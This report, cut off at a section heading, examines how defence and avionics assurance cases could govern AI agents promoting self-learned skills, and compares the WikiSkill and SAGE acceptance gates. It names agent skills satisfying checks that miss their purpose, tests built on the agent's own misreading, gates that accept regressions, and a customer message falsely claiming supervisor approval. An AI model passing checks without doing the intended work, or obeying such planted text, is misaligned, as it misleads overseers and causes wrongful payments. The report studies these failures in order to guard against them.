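# Assurance cases as a test for promoting newly learned agent skills

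## Assurance cases and the promotion of learned skills

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers write one when no single test is enough to decide whether a machine or software may go into use. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Defence and aviation authorities use such cases, or rules with the same purpose, to decide what may enter service.

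A similar decision arises with AI agents, a newer kind of system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. These agents increasingly save procedures that worked and reuse them, so a person or a rule has to determine when an agent may use a procedure it taught itself for real work.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases spread after a series of accidents changed regulators' minds. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, includes the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash among them. The operators had safety standards and knew about the dangers, but they had not shown that they had thought the dangers through systematically. Before the accidents, regulators had mostly prescribed how to build things and treated compliance as safety. Afterwards, they began to ask operators to argue that their systems were safe.

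Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines a safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that people can use a system with acceptable safety in a given context. The argument is for acceptable safety because nobody can reach absolute safety, and it is limited to a context because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly. Kelly challenges the reader to argue that a house brick is safe. A system can be a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures. A learned skill is often a set of operating procedures, so safety cases can be adapted from oil platforms to agents more easily than it might seem.

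A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an exposed drive belt. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers reduce risk by making the hazard rarer or its effects less severe, and must then show in the assurance case that the remaining risk is tolerable.

Every assurance case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim is a true-or-false statement. Evidence can be a test result, an inspection, a statistical analysis or a formal proof. The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim, and it is the part people often leave out. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, often found hundreds of pages of failure analysis but very little on how the analysis related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess the connection.

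Arguments also differ in strength. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks deterministic arguments, such as formal proof, first, followed by statistical arguments, independent review, and indirect arguments, such as the claim that competent staff followed a good process.

### Drawing the argument

Long arguments are hard to check in prose, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. The most used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains its definition, and the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lists six elements and two types of link.

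A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it; SCSC compares it to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. A solution is a reference to an item of evidence. A context element defines the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and a justification gives the reason for choosing a claim or strategy.

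A "supported by" link runs from a goal to the strategy, smaller goals or solution that support it. An "in context of" link attaches a context, an assumption or a justification to a goal or a strategy. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where they are attached, while a justification applies only to the goal or strategy it is attached to. Links may not form loops, so no goal may support itself, even indirectly.

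SCSC's running example is an industrial press. Cut down to eight nodes, it reads:

1. Goal: the press is acceptably safe to operate within the CCC Whatford Plant.
2. Context of node 1: a description of the plant.
3. Strategy supporting node 1: address every identified operating hazard.
4. Context of node 3: the list of identified operating hazards.
5. Goal under node 3: the design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands.
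6. Goal supporting node 5: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
7. Solution supporting node 6: an inspection report.
8. Goal supporting node 5: the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage.

The full version has two more trapping hazards and a second strategy, compliance with the applicable regulations. The short version is unfinished. The inspection report supports the claim about the cage, but nothing supports node 8, so neither the claim about trapped hands nor the claim at the top is established yet.

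The author can gather the missing evidence, for example by tampering with the cage and recording what the press does. Failing that, SCSC advises weakening the claim until the available evidence supports it, then rewording every higher claim that depended on it. For the press, the final claim might be only that it is "acceptably safe to operate while the cage is in place".

Node 4 is the weak point because its strategy covers only the hazards on the list. If the engineers missed one, every statement below Node 4 can be true while the press still injures people. An author can at least state as an assumption that the list is complete. The Ministry of Defence warns that omissions are harder to find than errors in what is on the page, and that a badly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. SCSC likewise says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

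GSN began as a project at York in the early 1990s and drew heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis added a six-step method for building goal structures, which is still part of the standard. By 2003, safety justifications for Eurofighter avionics and the extension of London's Jubilee line had used the notation. Users from universities and industry agreed on the first community standard in 2011, and the third version followed in May 2021. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists two additions relevant to learned skills: a way to attach a separate argument about how much confidence a step deserves, and a way to record challenges to any part of the case and cross out the parts that those challenges defeat.

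The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, from the British firm Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes only the three node types in the name, and the author writes any context into the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds a useful refinement, the side claim, which states why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. In the press example, "the hazard list is complete" would be a side claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, uses CAE because newcomers find its symbols easier. The choice of notation otherwise makes little difference. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* illustrates a GSN goal with the same five sentences the firm uses for a CAE claim.

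### How an agent acquires a skill

A skill is a reusable behaviour that an agent has learned. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that picks the actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which the agent calls the skill. For instance, a refund skill might apply when a customer asks for money back (C), look up the order and request the refund from the payment system (π), stop when that system confirms or refuses (T), and take an order number and an amount as inputs (R).

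A tool differs from a skill mainly in its history. Li (2026) points out in *Dynamic Agent Skills* that the same Python function can be either. It is a tool if a developer supplies it, and a skill if the agent proposed it, revises it from experience and keeps it for later. A skill library is the collection in which an agent keeps its skills, together with some way of finding or combining them. Research on libraries that change over time is very new. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which stops at the end of May 2026, 103 date from that year.

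Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, learns skills in the usual way. A curriculum proposes tasks of rising difficulty, and when the agent succeeds at something new, its solution becomes a candidate skill. Voyager runs the candidate in the game and, if it works, stores it as a JavaScript function with a short description in plain language. It retrieves the function when a later task resembles the description. Other agents practice more before they arrive at a skill. Reflexion has the agent write comments on its failed attempts and try again using those comments. Jiang and colleagues distinguish such practice, which makes a procedure more reliable, from distillation, which changes its form, for example from a long record of actions into a compact function.

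How a skill is stored strongly affects what evidence can be gathered about it. A skill stored as text is a set of instructions that both the model and people can read, but the wording may be ambiguous, and ordinary software testing does not apply to it directly. A skill stored as code gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it like any other program, though it breaks when the services it calls change. A skill stored as a trained policy is held in the weights of a neural network, which nobody can usefully read, so a reviewer can only test how it behaves. Many current skill packages mix text and code in one directory.

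The skills that agents learn are not reliably good. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks from February 2026, on which human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered the rate by 1.3 points, and only one of five configurations improved. Those agents wrote their skills in one pass without checking them, and models have become much stronger since, so the figure may not hold for newer models. Voyager's self-written skills did help, probably because they were checked in a game environment that shows whether an action worked.

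### Why promotion is a separate decision

Learning produces a candidate, a procedure that has worked at least once. Promotion is the decision to allow the candidate's use in real work, within stated limits. Li treats the line between candidates and admitted skills as the most important boundary in a skill's lifecycle, because agents can produce plausible candidates with little effort and a library improves only if something filters them.

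A successful trial shows that one version of a skill handled one input, with certain permissions, on a certain day. Promoting the skill gives it standing permission to act on inputs that nobody has seen yet. A skill that works 95 percent of the time will probably pass a single trial, but it will fail about fifty times in a thousand uses. That failure rate may be tolerable for tidying up meeting notes, but it is too high for moving money.

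Failure rates are only part of the problem, because the world around a skill also changes. *SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) describes a data-cleaning routine that passed its tests but later deletes the records of anonymous customers after such records have become valid. It also describes a backup that passes every check on its file format but cannot be restored. Both routines still run, but the checks covered only what a monitor could observe, and a routine can satisfy every observed condition without doing what the user wanted.

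They propose attaching trust to a specific claim about one version of a skill in one context, together with its evidence, its assumptions and the known reasons why it might fail. The trust lapses when the assumptions no longer hold. For example, a skill may have passed its tests for refunds of up to $100 under a regional policy that requires no supervisor approval. If a request then arrives for $150 from a region where a supervisor must approve, the unchanged skill would still pass its old tests, but those tests don't justify paying the refund.

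Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they concede that existing assurance methods may already do much of what they propose. Their diagnosis still holds, because it concerns what a past success can justify. But it is hard to reconcile with promotion, because they would authorise each use, whereas a promotion authorises a whole class of uses in advance. The two are compatible only if the promotion's limits are precise enough to determine whether any given request falls within them. For example, "May issue refunds" is too vague, but "May issue refunds of up to $100 in region A under the first version of the policy" is precise enough.

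Self-improving agents already have acceptance gates, the rules or tests that determine whether a candidate is accepted. A gate often produces a score or a pass mark, which in Kelly's terms is evidence without argument. The result doesn't specify which uses of the candidate it is supposed to justify.

### Minimal evidence

A full safety case with hundreds of pages of analysis makes sense for a railway, but no one will write one for every candidate skill when an agent may produce several a day. The practical problem is therefore to work out the least analysis that would justify promoting a skill.

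Minimal evidence is the least evidence that supports a stated claim, given the stated consequence of the claim being false. Removing any item would leave the claim unsupported.

A skill therefore has no minimum amount of evidence until someone writes down a claim about it. Nobody can say how many tests a skill needs in general, but it might be possible to say how many would show that it pays refunds of up to $100 correctly in region A. Narrowing the claim usually lowers the requirement, as it did for the press. More serious consequences raise it, so a claim of correct output needs more evidence when the output is a payment than when it is a page of formatted notes.

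The removal test helps identify padding. The press's inspection report belongs in the case because the claim about the cage fails without it, but a second report by the same inspector on the same afternoon probably does not. Padding is harder to see with agents. If one model writes the skill, infers the specification, invents the test cases and grades the results, a single misreading of the task can affect every step. Cho and Gupta use a standard formula to illustrate how correlation reduces the value of repeated results, in which n results with a common pairwise correlation ρ are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Twenty tests with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two independent tests. They add that the formula does not measure confidence in a skill and does not directly apply when the correlation is unknown, as is common.

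A set of evidence can pass the removal test and still not be the least evidence needed to support a claim. For example, a formal proof and a long series of trials might each be enough on their own, but not if any part were removed. The least evidence is then whichever set takes less human and machine effort to produce.

The difficult word in the definition is "supports", because GSN gives no way to calculate whether evidence supports a claim. SCSC leaves the reader of a goal structure to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Engineers can base that judgement on decades of experience with presses, aircraft and signalling systems, but there is almost no such record for learned skills. Can an assurance case still be used to decide when an agent's newly learned skill may do real work, and what is the least evidence that would be enough?

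## What defence and avionics certification ask for

Defence and aviation engineers have had to decide for decades how much evidence is enough, and they do it in two different ways. In UK defence, the supplier argues that the system is safe, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In civil avionics, a committee drew up a list of objectives in advance, and airliner software has to meet the ones that apply. The standard that governs this software does not require an assurance case, although people often assume that the software comes with one.

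### The safety case in UK defence

Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (current edition Issue 8, October 2023), sets the safety rules for UK defence suppliers. It covers anything from a pump to a satellite link, but deals only with risk to life, meaning death, injury and damage to health. Few learned skills put anyone's life at risk, so the useful part for agents is the standard's decision process.

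The standard defines a safety case much as Kelly does, and clause 10.2 adds duties for the contractor. The contractor must provide evidence that the system meets every safety requirement, including evidence from subcontractors. The evidence must be objective where practicable, and diverse enough that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The contractor must also justify the methods used to look for hazards, explain how to deal with any shortfall, and maintain the case for the life of the contract.

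Clause 9.10, on evidence, requires the contractor to identify the most effective way of checking the requirements and write it into the safety plan. Tests are usually preferable, but sometimes only analysis is possible. For example, nobody can run a valve for long enough to measure a very low failure rate, so an engineer may combine the manufacturer's failure data with an analysis of how a fault would lead to the hazard.

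The same clause obliges the contractor to do work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. The review should be rigorous enough to find any requirement that was wrongly translated into the design. An accident in service may mean the earlier work was too weak. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, engineers must determine whether the behaviour is part of the design or counts against it.

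Tests that an agent writes from its own misreading of a task would not meet these requirements. If the agent wrongly assumes that a "refund" includes the original shipping cost, all its tests can pass without exposing the mistake.

The Ministry also ranks ways to reduce a risk, from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls, administrative controls, protective equipment and monitoring. For a refund skill, the equivalent of elimination might be a payment account that cannot pay out more than $100. A second model that watches the transactions is monitoring, so it ranks last.

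### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even a system that meets all its requirements leaves some risk. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the remaining risk to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Deciding what is reasonably practicable means weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it.

The Ministry of Defence follows guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which sorts risks into bands. If a risk is broadly acceptable, and no group or individual bears a relatively high share of it, following established good practice is enough. If a risk is tolerable only when it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the organisation must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce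 it whatever the cost.

The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. To apply the rule to money, suppose a skill wrongly pays one refund in 200 and the average refund is $100, so the expected loss is 50 cents per refund. A human check that caught every error might cost $2 per refund, four times what it saves, and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. To omit the check under ALARP, the supplier would have to show that four times the saving is grossly disproportionate, and the standard doesn't specify a ratio at which a cost becomes so.

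Only an "accountable person" with the authority to make executive decisions about safety, not the supplier, can make the final judgement on whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable. The safety case exists to support that decision. In military aviation, the accountable person is an Aviation Duty Holder or an Accountable Manager (Military Flying). A duty holder is legally accountable for the safe operation of the systems in their area. In its guidance on the standard, the Ministry of Defence adds that one of its own accountable people always keeps ultimate responsibility for risk to life, even when a contractor operates the system.

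A contractor with missing evidence can report the shortfall, give a rationale for operating the system anyway, and propose ways to mitigate the risk. If the contractor has no rationale, the problem goes to the accountable person and the safety committee. This separates the people who want the system accepted from the person who will be accountable if it kills someone. With an agent's acceptance gate, someone in the organisation would likewise have to be accountable for the decision to rely on a pass mark.

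The Military Aviation Authority regulates British military flying. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* makes the operator responsible for the safety case, since the operator knows how and why the aircraft will be flown. The case has to cover procedures and people as well as equipment. The Authority concedes that too many cases had become collections of evidence with nothing linking the evidence to a claim. The Nimrod Review, which examined a fatal 2006 air accident, made a similar complaint.

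The Authority contrasts this with commercial aviation, where the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate argument for their own part. That works, in its view, because all commercial flying takes place in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood context. Military flying varies much more, so somebody has to assemble the whole argument for each use.

Learned skills look more like the military situation. Two shops might install the same refund skill but have different payment systems, permissions and return policies. The developer can supply test results for the skill, but only the shop knows whether the tests resemble its own orders. The shop should therefore be responsible for the argument, even if most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. It should also check whether its contract includes the safety case, because the standard doesn't otherwise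 require a supplier to hand it over.

### What the Ministry asks of AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets extra rules for AI. They apply to language models in human resources software as well as to autonomous vehicles. The rules do not cover common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the resulting material carries little risk.

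For the Ministry of Defence, confidence in a system must match the reliance people place on it. The Ministry deliberately gives no scale of dependability. The "risk owners", the people responsible for the consequences, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate.

Engineers usually trace each software requirement down through the detailed design to the code, and back up. With machine learning, they often cannot do this at the level of detailed requirements, because the system learns the behaviour from data and nobody writes it down. The developer must then show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. A skill that an agent distils from a successful run has a similar gap, because there is a record of what the agent did but perhaps no statement of what it was supposed to do.

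Developers must test AI across its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant to handle, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when an input falls outside that domain. For the refund skill, this means testing requests for $99.99, $100 and $100.01, and checking that the skill refuses or hands over a request from the wrong region. After an update, developers have to test the old behaviours as well as the new ones. A separate team does the final verification, using data that must be kept separate from the training and development data.

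JSP 936 allows for individual wrong outputs in some systems, as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. Where AI replaces a person or an older technology, the developer may be able to argue that it carries no more risk than what it replaces. The Ministry's example is software that plans vehicle routes, which should be no more likely to fail than the human planner was.

This comparison is attractive for learned skills because there is often an incumbent to compare them with. But it requires knowing how often the incumbent fails, and many organisations have never counted their clerks' mistakes. A skill could also match the clerks' average error rate while making errors that clerks are unlikely to make and nobody is used to catching, such as issuing the same refund four hundred times in a minute.

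The Ministry also forbids adopting AI where doubt about the quality of the assurance work itself presents too much risk for the application. Vague requirements, broken traceability and unpredictable behaviour can all create such doubt.

In a cover note, the Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), also from the Ministry, describes its implementation of responsible AI as being at "a formative stage". The senior officers who oversee that work do not certify individual systems.

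The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook, which the lawyer Tom Whittaker says in *AI and Defence* contains templates, evidence requirements and routes for escalating problems. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Farrow, 2026) still lists eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, with the adequacy of evidence and argument at the top. UK defence has settled who judges whether evidence is sufficient, but has made less progress on how they should judge it. The American military faces the same problem, and Jin and Kapusta (2025) have proposed a framework based on explicit claims to help it field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

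### How York judges whether evidence is sufficient

Some of the most practical advice on the question is older than JSP 936. Issue 4 of the defence standard, from 2007, specified what contractors had to demonstrate but let them choose the method. Some projects struggled with that freedom. The Chinook Mark 3 helicopter team, for example, had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The Ministry therefore commissioned guidance, which Menon, Hawkins and colleagues summarise in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*.

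The York group defines assurance as justifiable confidence that a claim is true. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that reduces this confidence, such as an untested assumption. Nobody can know everything relevant about a piece of software and its surroundings, so every software safety argument has deficits, and the task is to find them and decide which ones matter.

Menon and colleagues assess a deficit in an assurance case by asking how important the affected claim is to the whole argument and how much the missing information would change confidence in that claim. A deficit with negligible impact is broadly acceptable, and the team can leave it alone. A deficit is intolerable if its potential impact is too high to justify under any circumstances. A deficit in between is tolerable only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to its impact. The group calls the result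 ACARP, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", by analogy with ALARP.

Suppose a team wants to promote the refund skill for region A and lists what it doesn't know. Nobody has tested refunds in foreign currencies, but region A trades only in dollars, so this gap is broadly acceptable. Nobody knows whether the skill pays twice when the payment system is slow to respond. An afternoon with a test account would settle that, and double payments could be expensive, so the team can't justify leaving it untested. Nobody knows whether a customer can get money by writing "the supervisor has approved this" in a message. If the claim is that the skill pays only valid refunds, this last gap is intolerable, and the team must close it before promoting the skill.

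Under the York guidance, a manager who reviews the argument can proceed, proceed with specified further work, repeat some steps, or stop. Before proceeding, the manager should see evidence that someone has looked for counter-evidence. The list of deficits can guide that search, because there may be counter-evidence where knowledge is missing. If the argument fails, the team can still consider using the software in different circumstances.

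ACARP is the closest these rules come to a test for minimal evidence. It requires a team to keep gathering evidence until the next item would cost far more than it is worth. That point may be different for agents than for helicopters. A helicopter maker can plausibly object to another month of flight trials, but a skill developer may be able to run a thousand more tests overnight for a few dollars. An independent expert's time remains expensive, so disputes over whether more evidence is worth the cost will mostly be about human review.

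The method's obvious weakness is that it depends on judgement at every step. Menon and colleagues think that a formal calculation of costs and benefits is possible in theory but that a qualitative comparison will often be more useful, so two competent teams could stop in different places. Menon and colleagues also warn that a deficit that is harmless in one system may be intolerable in another, so no one can reuse an approved pattern of argument without adapting it.

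In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly propose that the only way to tell whether evidence is sufficient is to consider how well it supports specific, explicit claims, so following a generic list of recommended tests can't show that it is. Civil avionics nevertheless relies on a generic list, and airliners are very safe.

### Objectives for airliner software

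The list is in DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in December 2011. American and European regulators accept it as one way to show that airborne software complies with the airworthiness rules, and nearly everyone uses it.

Before applying the list of objectives, engineers assess the whole aircraft system to determine the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software level, which sets how many objectives the applicant must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the item's developer must do the checking.

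| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or increase in the crew's workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 26 | 2 |
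| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The objectives follow the development process. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, the detailed requirements with the high-level ones, and the code with the detailed ones. Tests must cover the requirements and, at the upper levels, also exercise the structure of the code. Level D omits most of the checks on detailed design and code, so the number of objectives drops from 62 to 26.

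Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. One concerns compiled code that engineers cannot trace back to the source. The other is a demanding measure of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a refund skill pays if the order exists and either the amount is at most $100 or a supervisor has approved it. Those three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

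1. The order exists, the amount is within the limit and there is no approval. The skill pays.
2. The order does not exist, and everything else is as in test 1. The skill refuses.
3. The order exists, the amount is over the limit and there is no approval. The skill refuses.
4. The order exists, the amount is over the limit and a supervisor has approved it. The skill pays.

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the effect of the order, tests 1 and 3 the effect of the amount, and tests 3 and 4 the effect of the approval. An engineer can apply this method to a skill stored as code, but a skill stored as written instructions has no branches to count, and a trained policy has nothing that corresponds to a decision in source code. Aviation regulators have been working on separate rules for machine learning.

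Meeting the objectives for a level does not establish a failure rate for the software. Aircraft designers set numerical targets for whole systems, but testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates for software, so DO-178C relies largely on the quality of development and checking. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly object that standards of this kind leave a "large inductive gap". A careful process makes dangerous errors less likely, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

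### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C mentions assurance cases only as one technique for justifying an alternative method. An applicant who follows the normal route has to show that the software meets the objectives, but does not have to argue that meeting them makes it safe. The document also contains no explanation of how the objectives together make software safe.

In *Explicate '78* (2015), part of a project sponsored by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, NASA researcher Michael Holloway set out to reconstruct the missing argument. In his reconstruction, the argument reduces safety to correctness. It assumes that the requirements given to the software team by the system engineers are already safe, so software that implements them correctly will be safe too. The objectives exist to justify confidence in each step from requirements to working code.

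The argument holds only if the software's requirements are right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of bad data from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements and the assessment of how pilots would respond were flawed. DO-178C leaves both to other processes.

Learned skills are weakest in their requirements. An airliner's requirements come from system engineers who have studied the hazards before anyone writes the code, whereas an agent often starts with a one-line request and infers the rest. Checking that a skill correctly implements the agent's own reading of the task would repeat most of the work in DO-178C, but that work is only meaningful if the requirements are sound, which can't be assumed here.

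### The two approaches applied to a learned skill

Both regimes put the burden of proof on whoever wants the system in service. A defence contractor must show that the evidence is sufficient, while an avionics applicant must show that the software meets the objectives in DO-178C. The committee that wrote DO-178C made the harder judgement that those objectives are enough.

For the refund skill, a defence-style review would start with how it could cause harm in one particular shop. The shop would need an argument covering each of those harms, diverse evidence, a list of known gaps, and a manager willing to accept the remaining risk. An avionics-style review would start by classifying the worst effect of a wrong refund. The developer would then have to write down the requirements, trace them to the code and back, and meet a fixed set of test and review objectives.

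The avionics approach would also restrict the use of AI as a checker. Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the applicant must qualify the tool. A model that writes a skill is less of a problem, because people and other software can verify the skill afterwards. But if a model grades the skill without any further check, developers would need evidence that the model is reliable.

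Fixed objectives are predictable, and an auditor can check them without being swayed by a well-written argument. They also make it harder for an applicant in a hurry to bargain over the standard. But they suit products like those the committee had in mind when it wrote them. The list omits the reason for each objective, so it gives little help in finding a substitute when an objective makes no sense for a new technology.

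A safety case can handle unfamiliar technology better because its author has to explain why the system is safe. But a safety case takes too much work to write for every candidate skill, and its quality depends on the author's honesty and the reader's ability.

A workable compromise would be to write one full argument for a narrow class of skills, such as refunds under $100 through a particular payment system, and derive a fixed list of checks from it. The accountable person would approve the argument and the list together. Software could then apply most of the checks to each candidate. A candidate outside the class would need its own case. The list would resemble DO-178C, except that anyone who wanted to drop or replace a check could look up why it was there.

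## How self-improving agents admit new skills today

The acceptance gates of self-improving agents come from machine learning, where researchers test a change on tasks they have set aside and keep the change if the score goes up. The gates published in 2026 differ mainly in what they compare and how clear an improvement they require.

### Keeping whatever raises the score

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research project, uses one of the simplest gates. An agent works through some training tasks, and a language model analyzes the results and proposes a change to one skill. The agent then attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the change in place. The system keeps the change if the average validation score beats the best so far, and otherwise restores the old skills. This process repeats for up to eight rounds.

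Across five benchmarks, the skills this loop produced raised the average score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 49.5 to 68.1 percent. But the rule has two faults, and both matter more for a payment system than for a benchmark.

A skill's average score can rise even as it gets worse at things it used to do well. Suppose a shop tests its refund skill on 100 past requests, and the incumbent handles 80 correctly. A candidate fixes 11 of the 20 failures and breaks 10 of the 80 successes. It scores 81, so the gate accepts it. If the 10 broken cases are all refunds that needed a supervisor's approval, the candidate has made 11 small corrections but also 10 unauthorised payments.

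*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such regressions are by running a gate of this kind on five benchmarks with four openly available models. Depending on the model and benchmark, accepted edits broke between 2.4 and 45.6 percent of the tasks that the current skill had solved. The lowest figure was on the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, and the highest was on OfficeQA, where the agent has to find figures in long financial documents.

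The other fault is that the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Wang and colleagues call this the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis. If eight candidates each solve any given task half the time, just as the incumbent does, and the gate tests each on 10 tasks, the best of the eight will score about 7.2 on average. The chance that at least one of them beats an incumbent score of 5 is about 98 percent, so the gate will almost certainly accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

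Ten tasks is a realistic size for a validation set. Tang and colleagues followed earlier work in using 10 to 40, and they acknowledge that sets this small make the gate's decisions noisy. They averaged the results of three full runs, which makes their comparison between methods more reliable but doesn't help a team that runs the process once and installs the result.

A lucky score also makes it harder for better candidates to be admitted later, because it becomes the score to beat. If a candidate that solves half the tasks on average gets 7 out of 10, a later candidate that averages 60 percent has only about a one in six chance of beating it.

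Even a perfect validation score can mislead. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved all 18 validation tasks on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, before it had learned any skills, so the loop stopped without proposing a skill. But it solved only 85.9 percent of the 134 test tasks, which left room to improve.

### Counting wins and regressions

Wang and colleagues replace this gate with SAGE, which shares its name with an older system in Li's survey. SAGE takes the current skill, a candidate edit, a set of validation tasks, and a checker that marks each attempt right or wrong. The agent attempts every task twice, once with each version of the skill. A task counts as a win if only the edited version solves it and as a regression if only the current version does. The test ignores tasks that both versions solve or both fail, since these don't show which version is better.

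Write w for the number of wins, ℓ for the number of regressions, and λ for the penalty weight, which is how many wins it takes to make up for one regression. The weight is at least 1. SAGE accepts the candidate only if it meets three conditions:

- The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is above zero.
- A result this good would be unlikely if the candidate were only breaking even.
- The regressions make up no more than a set fraction of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

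The middle condition is the statistical test. Let q be the candidate's long-run share of wins among tasks where the two versions differ. The candidate breaks even when its wins exactly pay for its regressions, so q = λ(1 − q), which gives q = λ/(1 + λ). That is one half when the weight is 1 and two thirds when it is 2. The test then calculates the probability of seeing at least w wins among the w + ℓ differing tasks at the break-even rate:

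p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w]

Here Bin is the binomial distribution, which describes repeated tosses of a possibly biased coin. The candidate passes if p is below a chosen level, such as 5 percent. With a weight of 1, this is the standard one-sided McNemar's exact test.

Five wins and no regressions pass at the 5 percent level with a weight of 1, because the chance of five heads in a row is 1/32, or 3.1 percent. Four wins do not, at 6.3 percent. With a weight of 2, each win has a break-even probability of two thirds, and seven wins in a row would still happen 5.9 percent of the time. The candidate needs eight, which brings p down to 3.9 percent. A few regressions raise the requirement quickly:

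| Regressions | Wins needed, weight 1 | Wins needed, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |

The refund candidate with 11 wins and 10 regressions has a p of exactly 50 percent at a weight of 1, so SAGE would reject it.

The cap on regressions is a separate condition because enough wins can outweigh almost any number of regressions. A candidate with 40 wins and 20 regressions passes the test at a weight of 1, with p below 1 percent. But if the incumbent solved 100 tasks, the candidate has broken a fifth of them, and a 5 percent cap would reject it.

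A very small validation set can also make the test impossible to pass. On an 18-task set like WikiSkill's, if the incumbent already solves 14 tasks, a candidate can improve on only four, too few to reach the 5 percent level even if it solves every task. SAGE then keeps the incumbent, even though the candidate may be better.

To compare the gates fairly, Wang and colleagues took every edit from the same optimizer, SkillOpt, and gave both gates the same number of proposals and the same computing budget. They tested four models on five benchmarks. SAGE had a lower regression rate than the simple gate in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same rate in the other. With the DeepSeek-V4 model, the regression rate on OfficeQA fell from 42.8 percent to zero.

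A gate that rejected everything would also have no regressions, so the final scores are the better evidence. SAGE had the highest score in all 20 combinations, averaging 8.7 points more than the simple gate. On OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4, the score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. Comparing the two versions task by task accounted for 6.2 points of the average gain, and adding the statistical test accounted for the other 2.5.

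The 5 percent level applies to a single comparison between a candidate and the incumbent. SAGE reuses the same validation tasks for every new candidate, and Wang and colleagues concede that they do not control the error rate over a whole run. If an agent proposes 20 worthless edits and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. That chance rises with each further edit, which is another, milder form of the optimizer's curse.

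SAGE also needs someone to choose the weight, the cap and the significance level. Wang and colleagues tuned all three on held-out data but did not report the values. In a shop, these values determine how many customers' refunds may go wrong in exchange for fixing others, so someone with authority over refunds ought to set them.

### Protecting old answers and testing where a skill applies

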